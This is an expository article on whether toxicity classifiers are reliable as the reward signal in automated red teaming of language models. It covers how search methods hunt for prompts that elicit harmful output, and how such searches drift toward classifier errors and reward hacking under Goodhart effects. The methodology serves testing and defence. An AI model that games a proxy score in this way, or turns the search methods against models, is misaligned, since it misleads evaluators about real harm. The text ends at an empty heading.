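# How reliable toxicity classifiers are as the reward for an automated search

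## How a toxicity score becomes the target of a search

Automated red teaming tests a language model by using software to search for prompts that make the model produce harmful text. Developers use it before release because hand-written tests are slow to produce and tend to miss entire types of failure. A toxicity classifier usually judges whether each of the thousands or millions of responses is harmful. The classifier is a model that takes in text and returns a number, most often between 0 and 1.

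Many of these classifiers come from comment moderation. The best known is Perspective API, a free web service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service.

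A toxicity classifier such as Perspective can work tolerably well on a newspaper's comments and still mislead a red-teaming search, even with the same error rate. People write the comments for their own reasons, whereas the search selects text because it scores high.

### Generator, target and oracle

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that later work still builds on. A prompt generator, itself a language model, writes a test prompt, and the target model answers it. An oracle, which is the classifier or judge that the tester treats as the truth about harm, then scores the answer. The oracle can be any function r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a verdict, even a short Python script that looks for social security numbers.

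A toxicity score becomes the target of a search when it influences what the generator writes next. Perez and colleagues tested a version without this feedback. They sampled half a million questions from a 280-billion-parameter model and put them to a chatbot built on the same model, and their classifier flagged 3.7% of the replies (18,444). A version with feedback gives the generator earlier questions as examples to imitate, favoring those whose replies scored higher. It picks each example with probability proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where r is the reply's score and T is 1/10, so a question whose reply scored 0.9 is about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one whose reply scored 0.1.

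They also trained the generator by reinforcement learning, with −log(1 − r) as the reward. Raising a reply's score from 0.99 to 0.999 increases this reward as much as raising it from 0 to 0.9. Much of the training pressure is therefore to raise scores that are already near the top of the classifier's range, where the differences may not correspond to anything a reader would notice.

Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025), in *How Toxic Can You Get?*, use evolutionary search instead. Their tool, EvoTox, starts from a seed question, has a language model rephrase it in several ways, sends every version to the target, and uses the best-scoring one as the parent of the next round. Perspective gives EvoTox six scores (severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content). EvoTox combines them into a single score, called fitness in evolutionary search, by taking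 either their average or their maximum.

All of these searches push up much the same quantity. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, write the reinforcement-learning version as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta,\; y \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,p_\psi(c = 1 \mid x, y)\,\big] \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

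Here $p_\theta$ is the generator, with adjustable parameters θ, and $p_\phi$ is the target. The expression in square brackets is the oracle's probability that the response y to the prompt x is toxic. The term after the minus sign is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the generator has drifted from $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the ordinary language model it started as. This term is meant to keep the prompts close to natural language, and λ sets its weight. Without this term, the objective is the expected oracle score of the response.

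The search is guided only by the classifier, which was trained on data labelled by people. No term in this expression measures how human readers would judge y.

### What the different oracles measure

Lee and colleagues used two classifiers in one study. For the older targets, GPT-2 and Dolly, they used a hate-speech classifier based on RoBERTa, a general text-encoding model that researchers fine-tune on labelled examples. For targets with safety training, they used Llama Guard, Meta's open guard model. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma take their definition of harm from a written policy in the prompt, so whoever writes the policy chooses the definition, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. Other testers use a rubric-prompted judge, a large general-purpose model that receives grading instructions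 along with the text. Testers can also use OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free service that scores text in thirteen categories of harm.

| Oracle | Input | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | One string of text, normally the response alone | Estimated probability that a reader would find the text toxic (disputed, see below) |
| RoBERTa hate-speech classifiers | The response alone, or prompt and response together | The model's probability for the label "toxic" or "hateful" |
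| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Any text; prompt and response get separate scores | The model's confidence, category by category |
| Llama Guard, ShieldGemma | Prompt and response, plus a written policy | Probability of a verdict of "unsafe" under that policy |
| Rubric-prompted judges | Usually prompt and response, plus a rubric | A grade or a yes/no on the rubric's own scale |

A reply such as "yes, absolutely" can be harmless or vile depending on the question, and Perez and colleagues found that classifiers that ignored the preceding dialogue, including Perspective, had poor accuracy. But if the classifier also reads the prompt, the generator can raise the score by using wording in the prompt that triggers the classifier, whatever the target answers.

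Agreement among toxicity classifiers is weak evidence that any one of them is accurate, because classifiers with similar training data may well share their mistakes. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), a RoBERTa classifier's scores for the target model's responses correlated at 0.95 and 0.92 with two other toxicity classifiers' scores, but its labels matched GPT-4's in only about three quarters of cases.

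The scores from OpenAI's endpoint are easy to overinterpret. OpenAI's guide, *Moderation*, describes each one as the model's confidence that the text contains content in the category. A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, reproduces what looks like an older version of the documentation, which warns that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". The current guide has two other cautions that matter for a search. A refusal can still be flagged if it discusses harmful content, and OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so a threshold that worked last year may need recalibration.

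Accuracy also varies a lot by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports an area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, of 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Those figures come from test data that was publicly available when the model came out in September 2024. A search that maximises the highest of the thirteen scores can be misled by errors in the least accurate category.

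### Is a Perspective score a share of readers?

Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, describe Perspective as a simple web service that takes a string of text and returns a probability for each attribute. According to Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Researchers have also used this interpretation. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), for instance, treats a score of 0.7 as seven people in ten.

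The training labels support that reading. According to the notes on the documentation in ModsysML's *Google*, between three and ten crowdworkers tag each comment, and the label is the fraction who tagged it as toxic. But training on these labels doesn't guarantee that the score can be read as that fraction, especially for text unlike the training comments.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), an influential benchmark of toxic text from language models, defends reading Perspective's score as a probability on the ground that the model is calibrated by isotonic regression, which adjusts raw outputs to match the frequencies in a reference set. But Hartmann and colleagues report, citing Jigsaw's technical documentation, that the scores are normalised against data split evenly between toxic and non-toxic comments.

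It is easy to work out what an even split does. Suppose a score of 0.9 is exactly right on the balanced data, so that nine texts in ten with that score are toxic. The score then multiplies the odds of toxicity by nine. Now take a stream in which one text in a hundred is toxic. The odds start at 1 to 99, the score raises them to 9 to 99, and the chance that the text is toxic comes out at about 8%. (This treats every text as simply toxic or not, and assumes that toxic texts look alike in both places. Neither is quite true.)

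Human ratings support the same conclusion. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) grouped comments by Perspective score and compared the groups with people's ratings. Groups with higher scores had a larger share of toxic comments, but benign comments outnumbered toxic ones in every group except the highest, where the two were about equal. The comparison may slightly understate Perspective's accuracy, because a comment counted as toxic only if its median rating was "moderately toxic" or worse, a higher bar than a yes-or-no tag. Still, it seems safest to read "8 out of 10 people" as a description of what the labels meant, and not to rely on it for text that a search finds.

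Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of any input, a limit missing from its published documentation. The score for a response of several paragraphs therefore covers only its opening.

### False hits when harm is rare

The tester picks a threshold score and flags everything above it as toxic. Lee and colleagues use 0.5. In the Perspective guidance that ModsysML reproduces, the suggested thresholds are 0.7 or 0.9 for social scientists who study harassment, and 0.9 or 0.95 for researchers who filter training data.

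A flagged response that human readers do not find harmful is a false positive. In the 2021 rating study, for example, Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, but every rater found it not at all toxic. A harmful response that scores below the threshold is a false negative. Precision is the share of flagged responses that human readers confirm as harmful. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Perez and colleagues recommend that testers with a flawed classifier treat its flags only as candidates for people or other classifiers to check.

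How bad can precision get? Take 10,000 responses of which 10 are truly harmful, and an oracle that catches 90% of harmful text and wrongly flags 1% of harmless text. It catches 9 of the 10. It also flags 1% of the other 9,990, which is about 100. The tester now has 109 hits, 9 of them real, and a precision of about 8%. In general, if π is the share of responses that are harmful, t the share of harm that the oracle catches and f the share of harmless text it flags,

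$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

When harm is rare, precision depends almost entirely on how π compares with f. To reach 50% precision in this example, the oracle could flag only about one harmless response in 1,100. If π rises to 3.7%, the rate Perez and colleagues measured for their chatbot with their classifier, the same oracle has a precision of about 78%. So a classifier that worked respectably on the chatbots of 2022 can return mostly false positives on a model that misbehaves once in a thousand replies, even though its error rates haven't changed.

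Repeated sampling also makes a false positive more likely. If the oracle has an independent 1% chance of flagging each of 100 harmless responses, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. A search that samples up to 100 times and stops at the first flag will therefore, more often than not, report success against a target that produced only harmless responses. Taking the maximum over several attributes has a similar but smaller effect. Six scores, each with an independent 1% error rate, would together flag nearly 6% of harmless text.

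Real samples are not fully independent, though. A classifier's mistakes depend on features of the text, such as a topic, a dialect or a single word, and responses to the same prompt tend to share those features. Hartmann and colleagues recall that in Jigsaw's own early tests, harmless sentences scored as toxic merely for naming an identity. In an extreme case, one prompt in a hundred draws harmless responses that the classifier always flags as toxic, and the other ninety-nine never produce a false positive. The average error rate is still 1%, but a hundred samples from one randomly chosen prompt now contain a false positive with probability 1%, compared with 63% if the errors were independent.

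But a search tries many prompts. Over a hundred different prompts, it again has a 63% chance of finding one that produces a false positive every time. To the tester this looks like a reliable vulnerability, because rerunning the prompt, the obvious check against a fluke, gives the same result.

### Choosing the highest score

Most searches don't only count flags; they also keep the responses with the highest scores. This selection has its own effect, which we can calculate exactly if we assume that the score S is the sum of true harm H and an independent error E. We take H to be normally distributed with mean μ and variance $\sigma_H^2$, and E to be normally distributed with mean zero and variance $\sigma_E^2$.

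Since the error is independent of the harm, the covariance of H with S is just $\sigma_H^2$, and the variance of S is $\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_E^2$. For jointly normal variables, the expected value of one given the other lies on a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid S = s] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_H^2}{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_E^2}\,(s - \mu)$$

The amount by which a high score exceeds the average divides between harm and error in proportion to their variances. If the two variances are equal, half of the excess reflects actual harm. Selecting more strictly for high scores increases the expected harm but doesn't change this proportion.

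How much of a high score reflects real harm depends on the target model as much as on the classifier. A model that complies with half of all bad requests gives a search much more variation in harm to select from than one that refuses nearly everything, because almost all of the second model's responses are equally harmless. If the standard deviation of harm is a tenth of the standard deviation of classifier error, the best of 1,000 responses will score a little over three standard deviations above the mean, and about 99% of that lead will be classifier error. This is a problem because well-defended models are the ones that most need a sensitive test.

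One reason not to push the conclusion too far is that the error variance isn't fixed. If a target refuses in much the same words every time, the classifier's errors vary little. Lee and colleagues saw something like this when one of their baselines, a reinforcement-learning method with a bonus for novelty, found no prompts that scored above 0.2 on Gemma-2b-it or Llama-2-7b-chat. That search at least produced no false positives. They become a problem when the classifier's scores for refusals vary, as they can with an endpoint that sometimes flags a refusal for mentioning the subject of the request.

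The other reason is that the calculation assumes a normal distribution. Real harm from a safety-trained model is closer to mostly zeros with a few large exceptions, and if the sample contains one of those exceptions, it may well rank first because it really is the most harmful output. The base-rate calculation suits that case better. Still, the results of both calculations move in the same direction as the target improves.

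### A search that moves towards the errors

Someone who draws a thousand responses from a fixed generator and keeps the best will collect classifier mistakes at roughly their natural rate. A search that updates its generator changes that rate. If the classifier mistakenly gives high scores to some family of prompts, each round contains more of that family than the last. An error rate of 1%, measured beforehand on ordinary text, then no longer applies to the text the classifier scores.

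Lee and colleagues wrote that if they weighted the toxicity reward too heavily relative to the naturalness of the prompt, their own generator would likely produce prompts from "potentially spurious modes of the toxicity classifier".

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

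Regressional Goodhart is the effect calculated in the previous section, where selecting on an imperfect measure also selects on its noise. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches values so unusual that the ordinary relation between measure and goal no longer holds. A classifier trained on newspaper comments may be wrong about strange text that a generator has refined over ten thousand steps. Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated without one causing the other. Swearing accompanies abuse in comment threads, so a search can raise the score by eliciting swearing without increasing abuse.

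Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims who knows the measure and games it. A generator under training arguably doesn't qualify, and its seemingly cunning prompts are better understood as extremal and causal failures found by trial and error. A developer who tunes a model against the same classifier that outsiders will later use to test it comes closer. Hartmann and colleagues describe a related but less deliberate case, in which developers used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models, so filtering mistakes could not show up in the grades.

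The best-known measurements of the effects of increasing optimisation pressure concern reward models, which score a chatbot's answers as a stand-in for human preference. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton wanted to measure the true quality of the answers at every stage of optimisation. Human ratings on that scale would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

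The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed, levelled off and then fell. They plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the one they began with, and fitted one curve for best-of-n sampling (draw n answers, keep the top scorer) and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

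The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), then falls as the proxy score continues to rise.

The fall in gold score means that the simple model of the previous section has failed. Under that model, with independent normal errors, expected quality keeps rising with the score, only more slowly than the score does. The gold score also fell for best-of-n, where nothing updates the generator. The distinction between passive selection and active search is therefore less sharp than it first appears, because enough draws from a fixed distribution will also produce the strange outputs that a search finds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also found that a KL penalty, like the one in Lee and colleagues' objective, gave no measurable improvement in gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though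 they warned that this might depend on their settings.

These experiments don't apply directly to red teaming. They optimised answers, whereas a red-teaming search optimises prompts, which affect the score mostly through the target model's responses. This indirect effect may or may not slow the search's shift towards exploiting classifier errors, and the shape of the curves is a better guide than their exact values.

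Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues later gave the best-of-n result a theoretical basis in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). They proved that with an imperfect reward model, the method suffers from reward hacking once n is large, and that its best possible performance depends on coverage, roughly the probability that the starting model already gives to the desired responses. In a red-teaming search, the desired responses are harmful ones, and a target model that nearly always refuses gives them almost no probability.

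## Where toxicity classifiers and human readers disagree

A search exploits a classifier's errors, so it helps to know which errors the classifier makes on ordinary text, which people wrote without a score in mind. Most of the evidence comes from social media posts and comment threads. These errors are hard to measure because the human readers used as the standard disagree with one another, often by a lot.

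### How far readers agree

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* surveyed 17,280 people in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Each of the 107,620 comments got five ratings, and all five matched for only 15% of the comments. Two people rated one insulting tweet "very toxic", while the other three rated it "moderately", "slightly" and "not at all" toxic.

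The 15% figure makes people look more divided than they would be on a random sample of comments. The researchers deliberately took more comments from the middle of Perspective's range, where a pilot survey had found the least agreement, and they counted ratings of "slightly" and "moderately" as a disagreement. But even where the median rating was "not at all toxic", all five raters agreed only 28% of the time.

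Raters agreed even less about what was wrong with a comment. Those who found one toxic could tick any of five categories: insult, identity attack, profanity, threat and sexual harassment. When all five raters found a comment toxic, they ticked the same set of categories in 0.4% of cases. This is a problem for a fitness function like EvoTox's, which combines Perspective's scores for similar categories.

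Some of the variation depends on who the rater is. With other traits held constant, the odds that a participant called a comment at least moderately toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people as for others, and 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant. The odds were also 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of online abuse, but 22% lower for people who had seen others targeted.

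Personal thresholds handled these differences better than a shared one. Participants had also said which comments they would not want to see, and the researchers looked for the Perspective threshold that predicted those choices with the highest F1 score, once for everybody together and once for each person. F1 balances precision against recall, the share of unwanted comments that the filter catches. The shared threshold was right 37% of the time and the personal thresholds 68% of the time on average, which the paper reports as an 86% gain in accuracy.

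The gain from personal thresholds is less impressive than it sounds. The shared filter had a precision of 0.35 and an accuracy of 0.37, which implies that removing nothing would have been right about 60% of the time or more. Each personal threshold was fitted to about 30 ratings on average, and the paper describes no test on ratings held back from the fitting. For 21.6% of participants, the best threshold was zero, which hides every comment. Thresholds for demographic groups helped much less than personal ones, and the largest gain was 20.6%, for age groups. No threshold changes the order in which Perspective ranks comments, and a search follows that order.

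In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) calculated how much of a classifier's reported accuracy depends on ignoring disagreement among raters. The usual test compares the classifier with the raters' majority label. They instead compared it with each rater's own opinion, after estimating how often raters contradict themselves, because a label can be a mistake.

The main dataset was a collection of 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, which includes about 100,000 repeat ratings of a comment by the same person. If a rater departs from their usual answer with probability p, two of their ratings will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For comments that 55–60% of raters called toxic, repeat ratings differed 29% of the time, which gives a p of about 0.18. Removing these estimated slips raises the toxic share of a comment with six votes for toxic and four against from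 60% to about 66%.

A classifier trained with a popular design from a public Jigsaw competition had a ROC AUC of 0.973 against majority verdicts, but 0.726 against individual opinions. ROC AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, so guessing would get 0.5.

A more accurate classifier would hardly have done better, since even a hypothetical one that always matched the majority scored only 0.734. Its recall was 0.494, so about half of all individual judgements of "toxic" were of comments that the majority found acceptable. In the same exercise on a standard image-recognition dataset, the hypothetical classifier's accuracy was 91.1%, which suggests that the drop is due much more to toxicity than to the method.

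The size of the drop is uncertain, though, because another way of estimating slips gives 0.806 instead of 0.734. The figure is also a ceiling only for yes-or-no verdicts. A graded score that tracked the share of people who object could in principle rank comments better, and most searches use the graded score.

In red teaming, a classifier's precision is therefore undefined until the tester specifies which readers have to confirm its hits. Counting a hit as confirmed when any one of five readers objects to the text will give a higher figure than requiring a majority. But disagreement among readers doesn't explain every error, because some texts score high even though they seem harmless to nearly everyone.

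### Harmless text that scores high

Of the 100 comments in the survey for which Perspective's score most exceeded the raters' average, 82 scored too high because of profanity that raters did not find toxic. Another six were merely negative, such as "Song sucks". These figures cover only the worst errors, so they don't measure how often friendly swearing scores high.

This error comes from training. Raters ticked "profanity" for 59% of the comments they rated slightly toxic and 78% of those they rated extremely toxic, so a classifier that learns from such labels will give swearing a lot of weight. But people don't seem to define toxicity by swearing. When the researchers asked 79 people in a pilot what makes a post toxic, only 19% mentioned profane or obscene language.

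**Identity terms.** In Jigsaw's early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced these errors to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in a test sample from the same source were toxic. If that rate holds for the training set too, about 58% of the training comments that contained "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). A classifier that raised its score for any comment containing the word would have been right more often than not, and the data contained too few harmless uses to correct it.

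Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, nearly all of them harmless, to the classifier's training data. They chose the passages so that, at each comment length, comments containing an affected identity term were no more likely to be toxic than the average comment. They then filled sentence templates with different identity terms and measured how much the false positive rate varied from term to term. The variation fell by 29%, so most of it remained, and overall accuracy stayed the same. Adding the same number of random passages did not help, which confirmed that the classifier had seen too few harmless uses of the terms.

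Commercial moderation services still showed bias around identity terms in 2024. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five of them that year: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. One experiment replaced the name of a dominant group in a sentence with that of a marginalised group and compared the scores, which ran from 0 to 1. The word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average. Terms for LGBTQ+ people as a whole raised it by 0.05, and terms for Latino people mostly lowered it slightly. OpenAI's endpoint showed the least bias of this kind.

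These swaps usually changed the score more in harmless sentences than in hateful ones. A hateful sentence already scores near the top of the range, so one more suspicious word can't add much. This error can therefore raise scores the most in a search that starts from harmless responses.

**African American English.** *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with no identity term. Perspective rated "I saw him yesterday" at 6% for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, at 95%.

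In one study, researchers trained classifiers on two widely used sets of labelled tweets and estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. One classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in what the researchers call White-aligned English. With the other dataset, the rates of false "abusive" labels were 26.0% and 4.5% respectively. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found systematic racial bias in the results.

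Overall accuracy hid the problem. The classifier with the 46.3% error rate on harmless tweets was right about 94.3% of all tweets in African American English, compared with 87.5% of the others. The people who built its training set had collected tweets by searching for terms from a hate-speech lexicon, and more than three quarters of those tweets were labeled "offensive". When harmless examples are that scarce, a classifier can get nearly half of them wrong with little effect on its overall accuracy.

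Part of the error comes from the raters. Sap and colleagues had new raters label 1,351 tweets and told some of them which dialect a tweet was probably in. For tweets in African American English, the average answer to whether anyone could find the tweet offensive fell from 0.55 to 0.44, where 0 is "no" and 1 is "yes". A classifier trained on the uninformed labels learns the raters' misreading along with everything else, and it will look accurate in any test that uses more labels of the same kind. (Three quarters of the new raters were white, and some may have changed their answers so as not to seem prejudiced.)

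**Counter-speech, negation and reclaimed words.** People who object to abuse often repeat it. Staff at organisations that work on online hate told Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) that moderation systems flag people for quoting an attack to condemn it. The paper, *HateCheck*, introduces 3,728 short sentences for testing hate-speech classifiers, divided into 29 tests that each isolate one ability. Five people checked every sentence, and the researchers dropped any on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, so rater disagreement explains very little of what follows.

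The tests were run on Perspective, another commercial service called SiftNinja, and two classifiers built on BERT, a general text-encoding model. The table shows the share of sentences that three of these classifiers got right in eight of the tests.

| Type of sentence | Correct label | Perspective | BERT classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a group scum or pests | Hateful | 98.6% | 91.4%, 80.7% |
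| Demeans a group by implication | Hateful | 85.0% | 71.4%, 61.4% |
| Mentions a group neutrally | Not hateful | 84.1% | 20.6%, 58.7% |
| Praises a group | Not hateful | 54.0% | 21.7%, 52.9% |
| Uses a reclaimed slur | Not hateful | 28.4% | 39.5%, 33.3% |
| Tells someone to stop insulting a group | Not hateful | 18.4% | 29.1%, 29.8% |
| Quotes hate in order to denounce it | Not hateful | 15.6% | 26.6%, 32.9% |
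| Negates a hateful statement | Not hateful | 3.8% | 12.8%, 12.0% |

The sentences in the last row have the form "No [group name] deserves to die", and Perspective flagged 96% of them.

Dixon and colleagues' explanation for identity terms probably extends to these cases. Training encourages a classifier to distinguish a hateful phrase from the same phrase in quotation marks or after a "no" only if the training data contain enough rebuttals and negations labelled "harmless".

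SiftNinja got 96.2% of the negated sentences right, but only because it flagged very little. It flagged at most 10% of the sentences in each test of explicit derogation. A low false positive rate alone doesn't show that a classifier understands negation.

HateCheck's percentages aren't error rates for ordinary text, because the researchers wrote the harmless sentences to resemble hateful ones as closely as possible, and the average sentence has fewer than nine words. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a later extension to ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

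### Abuse that scores low

Because classifiers rely on particular words, they also miss toxic text that doesn't contain them. ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of implicit hate used in the *Lost in Moderation* audit, includes a sentence that ties people's worth to the melanin in their skin. The sentence contains no slur and doesn't name a group, but almost all readers would recognize it as hateful.

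Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, a machine-written dataset, and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Amazon's service missed 51.9% of the hateful sentences and Microsoft's missed 63.9%. Perspective's misses aren't limited to machine-written hate, since it also missed 55% of the hateful posts in the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), a collection of real posts with a focus on stereotypes and implied insults.

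In HateCheck, by contrast, Perspective caught 85% of implicit derogation. HateCheck's sentences still name the group, as in "I'd rather die than date" followed by a group's name, and that name may well have raised the score. If so, identity terms account for some of Perspective's correct answers as well as its false positives, and a developer who removed the bias would probably lose some of those correct answers. This is only a guess, because the two tests differ in other ways too.

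To find out why the services missed some texts, Hartmann and colleagues masked words one at a time or in combination and observed how the score changed. They applied this to the errors on ToxiGen and on HateXplain, a set of short and mostly explicit posts, and then sorted 1,086 missed texts by hand. Implicit hate accounted for 19–28% of each service's misses. In another 8–15%, the writer referred to the target group by an indirect or unfamiliar name. In 4–9%, a positive word lowered the score.

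The services tended to miss hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the training data include too few examples of it, which would also explain why terms for Latino people lowered the score in the swapping experiment.

Human ratings of ordinary comments show a similar pattern. In the American survey, the researchers also examined the 100 comments whose toxicity Perspective most underrated relative to participants' ratings. Identity attacks on minorities, women and LGBTQ+ people made up 39% of them, and political messages another 17%. Threats of violence or rape made up 9%, which is perhaps more surprising, since threats tend to use explicit language.

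After Jigsaw updated Perspective's model and reported impressive results, Rosenblatt, Piedras and Wilkins (2022), in *Critical Perspectives*, tested it on a benchmark they had built from toxic language that earlier tests had overlooked. For comparison, they prompted GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, to do the same job. They still found what they call "troubling shortcomings" in Perspective across a number of their categories.

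All these figures largely leave out abuse that depends on context. HateCheck excludes anything that needs a surrounding conversation to interpret, and it excludes humour because people disagree too much about it. The American survey showed participants each comment on its own, to match what Perspective receives. Without the earlier messages, both the raters and the classifier will rate a remark as harmless if it is cruel only as a reply, and the test will count this as agreement. The measured miss rates are therefore probably too low for dialogue, which is what a red-teaming search produces.

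### Commercial services on human-written posts

The *Lost in Moderation* audit is the broadest comparison of the services, with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. The table shows the false positive and false negative rates it found on two collections of human-written text. Civil Comments has longer comments with mostly explicit abuse, while SBIC has more implied abuse.

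| Service | Civil Comments: harmless text flagged | Civil Comments: hateful text missed | SBIC: harmless text flagged | SBIC: hateful text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55% |

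A classifier's error rates depend on the text it scores. Perspective's ROC AUC was 0.972 on Civil Comments, which matches the 0.97 to 0.99 that its developer, Jigsaw, reports for its own test data, but Jigsaw also published Civil Comments. On the three datasets from other sources, Perspective's ROC AUC was between 0.70 and 0.83. A tester should therefore take the developer's figure as a measure of performance only on text like the developer's.

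Some of the failures were extreme. On 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, half of them hateful, Google's service flagged 385.

Most of these false positive rates are far above the 1% used in the previous section's worked examples. The lowest in the table is Perspective's 3.3% on Civil Comments, where it missed 20.9% of harmful text. If 3.7% of responses were harmful, those rates would give a precision of about 48%, and OpenAI's rates on SBIC would give about 17%. Precision should be higher on an unselected sample of a chatbot's answers, because its harmless answers are probably easier to classify than the harmless posts in hate-speech datasets, many of which discuss the same subjects as the hateful ones. However, a search would tend to move away from answers that are easy to classify.

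The audit's labels contain errors too. Two of the researchers reviewed 928 false positives by hand and judged that 2–13% of each service's false positives were hateful. They were unsure about another 9–17%. Their independent judgements agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). For Civil Comments and ToxiGen, the main comparison included only texts on which all the original annotators had agreed. This restriction makes the labels more trustworthy but excludes the contested texts, on which classifiers presumably do worst.

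The figures are also getting old. OpenAI's September 2024 model came out a month after the experiments ended, and Perspective is shutting down. A large language model can probably tell a quotation from an endorsement more reliably than Perspective can, but these results can't show by how much, because none of the five services is a guard model or a rubric-prompted judge.

### Which errors could a prompt reach?

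These studies scored existing texts and did not prompt a target model, so we can only infer how a search could exploit the classifiers' errors. If the oracle scores only the response, a prompt can exploit an error only by getting the target to write the kind of text that triggers it, and some kinds are much easier to get than others.

Counter-speech and negation look like the easiest disagreements for a search to exploit. When asked about a hateful claim, a safety-trained model will often name the group, restate part of the claim and reject it. It may add that nobody deserves to be treated that way. Such replies are close to the sentences on which Perspective did worst in HateCheck. A search against a well-defended model could therefore raise its score by collecting refusals and condemnations, even if the model never misbehaves.

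Identity terms are about as easy to elicit, because a polite question about a group will get a polite answer that names it. One such word, adding 0.24, would not lift a reply from 0.1 to a threshold of 0.5, but score differences well below the threshold can still affect the search. Under the sampling rule that Perez and colleagues used, with a temperature of 1/10, an extra 0.24 makes a question about 11 times as likely to serve as an example for the next round ($e^{2.4}$). Over many rounds, the generator could drift towards questions about the groups whose names raise the classifier's score most.

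Profanity and dialect depend more on the target's compliance, because it has to swear or write in a voice other than its default, and models differ in how readily they do so. Fiction may avoid this problem. Hartmann and colleagues summarise a study by Mahomed and colleagues in which GPT models wrote 3,309 synopses of popular American television shows. OpenAI's moderation flagged a substantial portion of them, although a plot summary can mention murder and abuse without harming anyone.

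The effects may be smaller in a chatbot's replies than those found with HateCheck, because a reply usually runs to several sentences and neutral prose around a quoted insult may dilute the score. All five services did better on the longer texts of Civil Comments than on the short posts of HateXplain, although the two datasets also differ in other ways. The position of the insult would also matter with Perspective, which scored only the opening of a long reply.

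False negatives, by contrast, earn the search little reward. If a prompt draws a veiled insult from the target and the classifier scores the insult 0.1, the search counts the prompt as a failure and tries others.

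## Harm that low scores hide

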